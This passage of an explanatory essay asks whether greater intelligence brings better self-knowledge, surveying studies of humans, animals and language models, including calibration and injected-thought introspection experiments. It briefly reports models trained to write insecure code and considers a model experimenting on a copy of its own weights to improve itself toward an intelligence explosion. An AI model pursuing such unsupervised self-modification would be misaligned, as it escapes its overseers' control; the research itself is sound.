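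Engineers rely on tests for most of what they build. Suppose a new version of a program passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were one in a thousand or higher, the chance of passing them all would be at most about 5 per cent. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, as long as the tests resemble the cases the program will meet in use. The tests do not prove that the program is sound, but the program can run the same tests on itself despite Löb's theorem.

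Yampolskiy reports that two researchers, Nivel and Thórisson, think programs that write their own code will have to rely on experiment, because proving each version correct is impractical. He adds that a proof of safety covers only the code it was written for, so a machine would need a new proof each time it changed its code. He suspects these proofs would be easier for small changes. A machine could also combine the two methods, proving what it can about its most important parts and testing the rest.

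Whether tests are enough depends on how many changes a machine makes. If it makes a billion changes and each has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious fault, it would introduce about a thousand serious faults on average. A 99 per cent chance of avoiding them all would require a risk of about one in a hundred billion per change. Ordinary testing could hardly show that the risk was that low, so such a machine would have a strong reason to use proofs.

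An intelligence explosion might need far fewer changes. A hundred improvements of 10 per cent each would make a machine nearly 14,000 times better at whatever they improved. If each improvement had a one in ten thousand chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 1 per cent. The machine could reduce the risk further by keeping its earlier versions and going back to one when something went wrong, unless the fault also stopped it from noticing.

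## Whether more intelligent people and animals know themselves better

People can't prove that their reasoning is sound either, so they have to judge their own reliability from experience. If self-knowledge grows with intelligence, more intelligent people should judge their reliability more accurately. Most research on this question concerns people's knowledge of their own abilities, which is the easiest kind of self-knowledge to check because researchers can compare people's self-ratings with their test scores.

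### How well people estimate their own intelligence

*How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) combined 41 studies in which people estimated their mental abilities and also took tests of them. The average correlation between estimate and score was 0.33, where 0 would mean that the two were unrelated and 1 that they rose exactly in step. If estimates and scores both follow bell curves, then when two people are picked at random, the one with the higher estimate will also have the higher score about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if estimates and scores were unrelated.

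Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, repeated the analysis with newer studies added. Across 115 samples totaling 36,833 people, they found a correlation of 0.30. In both analyses, people judged their ability with numbers most accurately. Patzl and colleagues suggest that everyday life gives people more feedback on their arithmetic, for instance when they split a restaurant bill.

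These correlations show that people have some idea of how intelligent they are, but not whether more intelligent people have a better idea. If everyone overestimated their own IQ by exactly 20 points, the correlation would be 1. A correlation of 0.3 could also occur if errors were equally large at every level of intelligence.

Comparisons between students and other people are slightly more relevant. Patzl and colleagues found higher correlations among university students than in the general population, but attribute this to the students' experience of taking tests and getting results. Freund and Kasten had found no significant difference between the two groups.

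### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people who are bad at something are also bad at noticing it, because doing a task well often takes the same skill as judging whether it was done well. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will make mistakes and fail to spot them.

Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell University undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar. In one study, 45 students answered 20 logic questions and then guessed how they had done compared with other students. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, below about 88 per cent of the class, but guessed that they were at the 62nd. The top quarter scored at the 86th percentile and guessed the 68th. This pattern, in which the least skilled overestimate themselves most, is now called the Dunning–Kruger effect.

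Critics reply that the pattern could appear even if skilled and unskilled people knew themselves equally badly. Most people think they are a bit above average. If every student therefore guessed that she was at the 65th percentile, regardless of her own performance, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 53 points. The top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by only 23. The top students would look more self-aware only because the guess was closer to their scores.

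The results of the logic study are much like this. The bottom quarter thought they had answered 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly, and the top quarter thought they had answered 14.0. Their actual scores were 9.6 and 16.9. On the grammar test, however, the top quarter guessed 16.9 and got 16.4, while the bottom quarter guessed 12.9 and got 9.2, so those students did have some idea of how they had done.

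Luck adds to the effect through what statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a student guesses the answers to ten true-or-false questions and sensibly estimates that she got five right. If she actually got two, she will land in the bottom group and seem to have overestimated herself, while if she got eight, she will land in the top group and seem to have underestimated herself.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, used methods meant to avoid these problems and found that people misjudged their intelligence by about the same amount at every level of intelligence. Hiller objected in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) that this result probably came from how they had converted people's self-ratings to a different scale. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* reported a reanalysis with the conversion Hiller recommended,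 which did not find the effect either.

These criticisms do not so easily explain one of Kruger and Dunning's results. They gave 140 students ten problems about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Half then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems, while the others did an unrelated task. When the students looked back at their answers, the training helped the weaker ones recognise how badly they had done. Their test scores had not changed, so bad luck during the test cannot account for the improvement.

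### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A single guess about one's overall score is a crude measure of self-knowledge, since it may be right by accident. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, instead asked people how confident they were in each answer. The participants, 151 university students and graduates, chose which of two shapes completed a pattern, a type of puzzle often used in intelligence tests. They each did 48 puzzles that measured skill, then another 90 in which they rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Because the first set measured skill and the second measured errors of self-estimation, regression to the mean could not create the Dunning–Kruger effect.

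The effect appeared anyway, but McIntosh and colleagues found that differences in self-insight did not cause it. The weaker participants were less confident than the stronger ones, and they overestimated themselves mainly because their scores were low, as in the example where everyone makes the same guess.

The confidence ratings are also more direct evidence on whether more able people know themselves better. People who solved more puzzles were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with a strong correlation of 0.67.

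There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose one student gets 95 of 100 two-choice puzzles right and another gets 60. If each either knows an answer or tosses a coin, the stronger student knew 90 answers and guessed 10, 5 of them correctly. The weaker student knew only 20 and guessed 80, 40 of them correctly. Even if both always know when they are guessing, the stronger student can be sure of 90 of her 95 right answers, while the weaker student can be sure of only 20 of her 60.

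Researchers therefore also measure metacognitive efficiency, how well a person judges her own answers given the information she has about the problem. *How to measure metacognition* explains that the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones rises with performance, whereas efficiency is measured relative to performance. Both students in the example would have perfect efficiency. McIntosh and colleagues found no reliable link between efficiency and skill at the puzzles. The correlation was −0.15, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.06.

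More able people knew more about which of their answers were right because they understood the puzzles better. They were no better at monitoring themselves. This also fits Kruger and Dunning's training result, in which students who had just learned to solve a problem could see which of their old solutions were wrong.

### Seeing one's own biases

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Someone with this blind spot might say that most people judge a plan by whether they like the person who proposed it, but that she judges it on its merits. A mind that wants to improve itself would benefit from recognising its biases, because they are faults in its reasoning.

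West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, compared people's blind spots with several measures of thinking. One was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. Another, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, was participants' self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. People who did better on these measures had blind spots that were no smaller and, if anything, slightly larger.

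A New Yorker article took this to mean that intelligent people are more prone to bias. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and colleagues said nearly the opposite, that most biases are weaker in people of higher ability.

An intelligent person who says she is less biased than average may therefore be right, in which case her "blind spot" is partly accurate self-knowledge. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* considers this explanation. But West and colleagues also tested people for the biases themselves, and those who didn't claim to be less biased than others were no better at avoiding them than anyone else. The study gives little reason to think that intelligence makes people better at seeing their own biases, though it doesn't show that intelligence makes them worse.

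### Introspection

In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, shoppers did not know that the position of the stockings had influenced their choice. People can also fail to notice that they are explaining a choice they never made. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

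These people cannot have been reporting the causes of their original choice, since they had chosen the other face. They might still have known what they thought of the face in front of them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often wrong about their current experience too. Many think they see a wide area clearly. But if they stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they can't tell which card it is until it is almost in the centre of their view.

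Neither experiment compared more and less intelligent people, so they show that introspection is limited but not whether intelligence helps. Schwitzgebel discusses a more relevant dispute. In the early 1900s, psychologists in Würzburg reported that people could have thoughts without any mental images. At Cornell, Edward Titchener trained his observers to introspect carefully, and they reported images where the Würzburg psychologists had found none. Perhaps the two groups' minds really did differ. If not, one group was wrong about its own experience, even though its members were intelligent and had practiced introspection professionally for years.

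### Fish that recognise themselves in mirrors

Animals can't describe their abilities or experiences, so researchers infer what animals know about themselves from their behavior. In the mirror test, a researcher puts a mark on an animal where the animal can see it only in a mirror. The animal passes if it looks in the mirror and then tries to remove the mark from its own body.

On a cautious reading of the evidence, only great apes pass the mirror test. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* gives a longer list that includes dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and house crows. All these animals are known for their intelligence, which might suggest that self-recognition requires intelligence and a large brain.

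The cleaner wrasse is a problem for this idea. It is a small fish with a tiny brain that eats parasites off larger fish. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, put a brown mark on the throats of 14 wrasse. All 14 scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. A follow-up study, *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, reports that ten more fish passed the mirror test. They didn't scrape their throats until they could see the mark in the mirror, and then did so about three times an hour.

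The wrasse may pass partly because the mark looks like a parasite, and wrasse spend their lives looking for parasites. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, which describes the original experiment, adds that a wrasse normally deals with a parasite on another fish by biting it. A wrasse that mistook its reflection for another fish should therefore bite the mirror. An animal that doesn't care about marks on its skin, or that relies mostly on smell, might fail even if it is more intelligent than a wrasse.

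Critics doubted that the original experiment showed self-recognition. The fish behaved strangely in front of the mirror, such as by swimming upside down, and the researchers thought the fish were checking whether the reflection copied them. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* calls that interpretation speculative and points out that it was hard to tell whether the marked fish were looking at themselves.

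Later experiments have answered some of these doubts. Before they had seen a mirror, wrasse attacked photographs of themselves as fiercely as photographs of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they were much less aggressive towards their own photograph than towards a stranger's. This is hard to explain unless the fish had learned what they looked like.

But a fish that recognises its face may still know very little about its mind. It uses the mirror to learn something about its body that any other fish could see, so it isn't introspecting. It needs a self-model, but perhaps only one that includes the look of its face and the position of its throat. The wrasse therefore shows that one simple form of self-knowledge doesn't require much intelligence. We can learn almost nothing from it about whether a more intelligent animal would know its own abilities or design.

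### Whether animals know when they are unsure

The uncertainty-monitoring task is a better test of whether animals know their abilities. An animal faces a series of choices, some easy and some hard, and can skip any of them. If it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, it should skip the hard ones.

In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues reported training a dolphin to press one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when it heard a lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial. The dolphin mostly used the third paddle for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to tell apart from that pitch.

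The dolphin might have felt unsure, or it might have learned that tones of a certain pitch rarely led to a reward. Robert Hampton designed a memory test for monkeys that makes the second explanation less likely. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose between taking a test on it and accepting a less attractive reward. It chose before it saw the test, so nothing on the screen showed how hard the test would be. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline, which suggests that they had some sense of whether they remembered.

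Clint Perry and Andrew Barron reported in 2013 that honeybees opted out more often when a choice was difficult, and did better on the trials they accepted. A honeybee has about a million neurons, and a human being has about 86 billion. Perry and Barron acknowledged that the bees might have learned to avoid certain trials without monitoring their own uncertainty, in which case the task doesn't always measure self-knowledge. Otherwise, the result suggests that an animal can know a little about its own abilities with very little intelligence.

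### How people learned what brains do

Intelligent people can be wrong about how their own minds are built. Aristotle was one of the most intelligent people of his time, but he thought the brain cooled the blood and the heart was responsible for perception. Introspection could not correct him, because thinking doesn't feel as if it happens in any particular organ.

People have learned more about how the brain works by studying brains from the outside than by observing their own minds. In the late nineteenth century, Santiago Ramón y Cajal used a stain invented by Camillo Golgi to see individual nerve cells under a microscope, and he concluded that the brain consists of separate cells. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley put electrodes into the giant nerve fibres of squid and worked out how nerve impulses travel. Neither discovery required the researchers to be good at introspection.

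Studies of other people have also revealed facts about memory that nobody had noticed by introspection. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved from day to day, although he did not remember having practised. Remembering an event and learning a skill must therefore depend on partly different processes.

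A biology student today is probably not more intelligent than Aristotle was, but she knows far more about the human brain because she can learn from centuries of other people's work. Intelligence mattered, since people had to think of the experiments, and no other animal has discovered nerve cells. But people were already intelligent enough to discover nerve cells thousands of years before they did so.

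This is a problem for the claim that a sufficiently intelligent mind will come to know its own design. Such a mind may also need instruments, records and other minds like its own to experiment on. A machine with all of these would be in a better position than Aristotle, even if it was no more intelligent.

### What people can tell us about much greater minds

All of the studies of people cover a narrow range of intelligence, and many cover only university students, which can hide a real connection. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and some kind of self-knowledge is 0.5 in the whole population. In a group whose intelligence varies only half as much, the correlation would be about 0.28. A weak correlation among students could therefore still mean a large difference in self-knowledge between people and a much more intelligent machine.

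The link could also change outside the range that researchers have studied. Differences in intelligence among giraffes presumably have no effect on how much they know about the brain, since they all know nothing about it. Someone who had studied only giraffes might conclude that intelligence was irrelevant to self-understanding, which would be wrong about people. Hofstadter suggested that there could be another such threshold above the human range, and comparing people with one another would not reveal it.

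Machines may also differ from people in ways unrelated to intelligence. The limits of human introspection may come from how human brains happen to be built. An engineer could give even a simple program an accurate record of the steps behind each of its decisions, while a far more intelligent program might have no such record.

The result about puzzles may be the most useful one for thinking about greater minds, because it has a clear explanation that does not depend on having a human brain. Any mind will find it easier to recognise its mistakes on problems it understands well. A more intelligent machine would understand more problems, so it would know better than people do whether it had solved them. But designing a machine more intelligent than itself would probably be one of the hardest problems it faced. On that problem, it might be more like the student who knows 20 answers and guesses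 80 than the one who knows 90.

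## Whether more capable language models know themselves better

Language models are better than people for testing whether self-knowledge rises with intelligence. The people in most studies differ fairly little in intelligence, but a company can train a small model and a large one in nearly the same way, and the large one will often solve problems that the small one can't. Researchers can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times, compare what it reports about itself with what it does, and read or change the numbers inside it while it runs.

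But models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe their thoughts and doubts, so they can convincingly describe an inner life whether or not anything inside them matches the description. Researchers therefore have to check each self-report against something else, such as a record of the model's right and wrong answers.

### Judging answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four models from the AI company Anthropic that had the same basic design but ranged from 800 million to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the larger models were better calibrated. The largest was well calibrated when the questions were in a suitable format.

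The larger models were also better at answering an open question and then estimating whether their answer was true. This isn't a very direct test of self-knowledge, because a person who knows who painted the Mona Lisa can judge anyone's answer to that question. In the puzzle study by McIntosh and colleagues, people who understood the puzzles better likewise knew more about which of their answers were right.

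Kadavath and colleagues then had models predict, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. To train a model to do this, they collected 30 of its answers to each of many trivia questions and taught it to predict what share were right. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the largest model estimated an 18 per cent chance that it would answer correctly. Its estimate rose to 78 per cent when they put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although it had not been trained on questions with articles attached.

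Researchers often judge such predictions by their discrimination, which is the chance that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question it got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A score of 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin. A model can be well calibrated without discriminating at all. If it gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives every question a 70 per cent chance of being right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish the 30 it gets wrong from the rest.

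After training only on trivia, the largest model's discrimination was 86 per cent on new trivia questions, 62 per cent on school mathematics problems and 61 per cent on story completion. Larger models generally transferred the skill to new tasks better than smaller ones, but even the largest was badly calibrated on some of them.

A model might predict which questions it can answer by recognising which are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size that had been trained on different text. On questions that only one model could answer, that model's estimated chance of answering correctly averaged 46 per cent for one model and 48 per cent for the other. On questions that only the other model could answer, the average was 41 per cent for both. The estimates therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

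ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model state how likely its answer was to be right. Some of the questions invited overconfidence, such as one about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Others were impossible to answer without having been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

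They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25 per cent confidence would score about 0.19. Within each generation, the larger model scored better than the smaller one, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation and much worse than guessing.

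These scores probably exaggerate how much self-knowledge improves with capability, because the Brier score, where lower is better, also improves when a model gets more answers right. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 95 per cent confidence scores 0.0475, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence scores 0.24. Each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but is no higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

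We can partly correct for this by measuring how much a model's score improves on the score it would get by stating its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7 per cent of the answers right, so it would have scored 0.143 that way, and its actual score was 28 per cent lower. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5 per cent right but scored 0.105, about half the 0.208 that stating 70.5 per cent every time would have given. By this measure, Gemini, the most accurate model, was worse than the volunteer at judging which of its answers were right. Part of the reason may be that strong models stated 25 per cent confidence on questions that seemed impossible, but guessed right more often than that.

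### Predicting success before a task

To improve itself, a machine would need to decide which improvements to attempt, so it would need some idea of what it could do before it tried. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's estimate of what it can do differs from its confidence in a particular answer, because it may answer the same question differently each time.

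Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked GPT, Claude and Llama models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but larger and newer models were generally no better at this. The Claude models were an exception, because the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart, but most Claude models were still worse at it than several of the Llama and GPT models.

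Kadavath and colleagues had found a steadier improvement with size, but they had trained each model on a record of its own successes and failures, while Barkan and colleagues questioned their models without such training.

They also tested whether models could learn from failure during a conversation. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts after it failed, only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 saw its results too, but it hardly changed its estimates of success or its choices, and it made almost nothing. Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down more of the contracts to which it gave a low chance of success, but its ability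 to tell which ones it could fulfil, already a little better than chance, didn't improve.

On longer programming tasks of up to 70 steps, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reason at length before they answer predicted their own success no better than models that don't.

Programmers can solve these tasks, so models may have learned from other people's writing roughly how hard they are. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used problems that nobody had solved. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already settled or badly stated. The model gave the remaining 87 an average chance of 62 per cent. If its estimates had been accurate,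 it would have settled about 54, but it settled nine.

Its estimates were still informative. Its discrimination was 71 per cent, and it settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75 per cent or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly treated a plausible first step as nearly a full proof.

The model chose the problems itself, which may have made it look more overconfident than it usually is. Even if its estimates were too high as often as they were too low, the problems it rated highest would include more overrated ones than underrated ones. But a machine trying to improve itself would have the same difficulty, because it too would pick the ideas that seemed most promising. Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model, so their study can't show whether a less capable one would have judged its chances worse.

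### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

A model could learn about its abilities from the same evidence as everyone else, so none of these results shows that it can introspect. Researchers look for introspection with a test of privileged access. They compare how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a different model predicts it after training on a large record of that behaviour. If the first model does better, it may be using information that isn't in the record.

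Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on three GPT models and a Llama model. For example, they might ask a model what the second letter of its continuation would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

At first, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model, along with other models, on examples of that model's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 per cent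 of the time. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved after the first 10,000 examples.

They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so it was not relying only on memorised facts about its old behaviour.

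Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then identifies the letter. This would explain why models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they could hardly compose a whole story before giving the first word of their reply. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give way to a user who questioned its answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

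GPT-3.5, the least capable of the four models, predicted its own behavior only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than another model could. Binder and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to work out an answer and examine it in a single step. If so, this kind of introspection requires some minimum capability, but four models are too few to show whether it keeps improving as capability rises beyond that minimum.

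Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found a weakness in the test. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and a model may predict its own behavior better than other models can simply because no other model is as similar to it. Similarly, a woman's identical twin might predict her choices better than a stranger, without access to her thoughts.

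They therefore compared 21 models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of almost identical sentences, they calculated which sentence each model was more likely to write, and asked the model which was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than a near-twin's.

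They found no such advantage, and there was none in a similar experiment on choosing the next word in a text. The results were the same when they considered only the largest models. These models did better when asked about grammar than their own probabilities would suggest, and the smaller ones did worse. More capable models were thus better at answering questions about English, but no better at reporting what they would write.

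*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this conclusion rests on not finding an effect. If the conclusion is right, the paper suggests, a model may know rules of grammar much as it knows a recipe for bread, separately from the knowledge it uses when it writes. The results are also compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves, whereas the 21 models had no such training.

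Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws and found that the models then produced statements such as "The code I write is insecure." Song and colleagues suggest that the models' original training text may have linked insecure code with such statements. If so, training a model to write insecure code might also make it more likely to produce the statements, even if it had no access to its own tendencies. A reader could also tell that the code is insecure by looking at it, so a correct description is not enough to show introspection.

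Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a definition that excludes such cases. A process counts as introspection only if it gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same or less computation.

They applied their definition to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

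### Detecting a planted thought

Researchers can test introspection more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models by changing their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. To find the pattern of activations for "dust", he recorded the activations when the model was asked to talk about dust and subtracted the average activations for other words.

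He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the pattern for a word to the model's activations while it replied. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported a thought and identified it correctly before the injected word had appeared in its text. After that point, the model might have worked out the answer by reading what it had written.

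Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected the patterns at the best place and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests that its true rate was below about 3 per cent. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not simply push the model towards answering "yes", by injecting patterns while it answered unrelated questions. In one of its odd failures, the model denied detecting an injection of "ocean" and then wrote that the ocean remained calm.

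The model usually had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had detected the injection.

In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. It must therefore have used some trace of its earlier activity as well as the text. With the pattern added, it claimed a choice it had not made, like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected.

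Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models, did best overall in Lindsey's experiments. But among the other seven, capability was not strongly related to success at detecting injected thoughts. Two closely related models from one company are weak evidence for a general trend.

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a Qwen model with only 32 billion weights could detect injections, as could two larger models. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the request. Including a document about introspection made the smaller Qwen model more accurate but reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. These figures are not comparable with Lindsey's 20 per cent, because the injection came earlier in the conversation than in his experiment. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*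 (2026) also found that open models were very sensitive to wording, but it still found some evidence of introspection after controlling for a bias towards "yes".

A model may detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reviews evidence that models detect that a concept has been injected far more reliably than they identify the concept, and that they cannot reliably distinguish a change in their activations from a change in the text they received.

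Another objection is that the injection might produce a correct report without the model consulting its own state. Adding the pattern for "bread" might make the model more likely to write "bread". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that two of the researchers who raised this problem, Morris and Plunkett, think it applies least to reports that an injection has happened. The pattern for "bread" has no obvious connection with the idea of tampering, so adding it should not by itself make a model report tampering.

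The experiments therefore give some evidence that models can introspect a little. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. The result for the smaller Qwen model also suggests that a model can detect an injection without being as capable as the best models available.

### What size and training each contribute

Released models differ in training as well as size, so it is hard to tell which improves their self-knowledge. Companies first train a model to predict text, then to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. Lindsey tested some models that had been through only the first stage. They often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and none gave more correct detections than false alarms. He also found that versions of some older models with less training to refuse did better than the ordinary versions, perhaps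 because the ordinary versions were reluctant to discuss their inner states.

Binder and colleagues found that training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent without changing the model's size. Researchers have also trained models to report injected concepts, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that the skill carries over to concepts absent from the training examples.

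Training can also make self-knowledge worse. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked badly calibrated after training on people's ratings of their answers. A simple mathematical adjustment to the models' probabilities removed much of the error, which suggests that the training had distorted how the models expressed the information but had not erased it.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) tested 12 leading models on chemistry questions and found that many of them gave nearly every answer very high confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better calibrated, but a model with only 8 billion weights came close to the best models in calibration after being trained specifically for it. It didn't need to know as much chemistry as they did, because a model that knows little can be well calibrated if it gives low confidence to the answers it is likely to get wrong.

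Special training probably helps so much because a model that learns only to predict text gets little practice at reporting its own ignorance, however large it is. Most of the text it learns from records what people know and don't know. If a person writes that she has forgotten a date, for example, that doesn't indicate whether the model knows it.

Researchers can also vary a model's capability without changing its weights, by changing how much it reasons. GPT-5's score on ConfidenceBench improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard amount, but high effort brought no further gain, at 0.121. ffrench-Constant and colleagues take these results as evidence that reasoning improves calibration, though some of the improvement may have come from getting more answers right.

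Larger size seems to help most when self-knowledge depends on knowing the subject, as when a model judges its own answer to a trivia question. It may also help a model apply a trained skill to new kinds of questions. So far, training has made a clearer difference than size to how well models detect injected thoughts and predict their own behaviour. Making a model much better at mathematics would therefore not necessarily make it better at reporting its internal states.

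### Whether models know their own design

Most language models can report that they are transformers, the usual design for such programs. Lindsey points out that a model can learn this from its training without inspecting itself, as a student can learn from a textbook that she has a cerebellum. The model then knows something about its own design, but this knowledge is much too general to help anyone build a better model.

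Models are less reliable at describing how they produce their answers. Lindsey notes that they can misdescribe how they do calculations internally. Binder and colleagues found some success when models predicted what they would write, but a model could predict the second letter of "Fuji" without knowing how it chose the word.

Unlike a quine, which contains a copy of its own code, an ordinary language model has no copy of its weights in the text it reads. It uses its weights to process that text, much as a person uses her neurons without being able to list them. This is one reason Zhang and colleagues call current models only "quasi-introspective". They also point out that the models pass information through a fixed series of steps for each word, which limits how much a model can work out about itself before it replies.

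A model could get around these limits by studying itself from outside. If engineers gave it its weights and software for running a copy and changing the copy's activations, it could repeat on the copy the experiment Lindsey ran on Claude. Lindsey knew which concept was present on every injection trial because he had put it there, while Opus 4.1 could name it on only about one trial in five. A model experimenting on its copy would also know which concept was present on every trial.

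This would not be introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, because an outsider with the same file and software could learn just as much with the same amount of computation. It could still lead to self-understanding, as a neuroscientist's experiments on other brains can, and the model would have the advantage of studying an exact copy of itself. Its success would depend mainly on its skill as a researcher.

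Its knowledge of its own abilities would matter more. If a model were as overconfident about its own design as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was about geometry, it would pursue many ideas that didn't work. But it could test each idea on the copy. If it wrongly attributed its mistakes in long calculations to one group of weights, changing those weights would not fix the mistakes, and it would have to look for another cause.

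## Whether an intelligence explosion requires self-understanding

A model that experimented on a copy of itself might learn how it works, but it may be able to improve without that knowledge. People often improve things they do not understand. Brewers improved their beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. If machines can improve minds in the same way, an intelligence explosion could happen without any mind understanding its own design.

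### Loosemore and Goertzel's prerequisite

Loosemore and Goertzel think an explosion cannot begin until a machine can understand its own design. They argue that any machine with human-level general intelligence would be able to do so:

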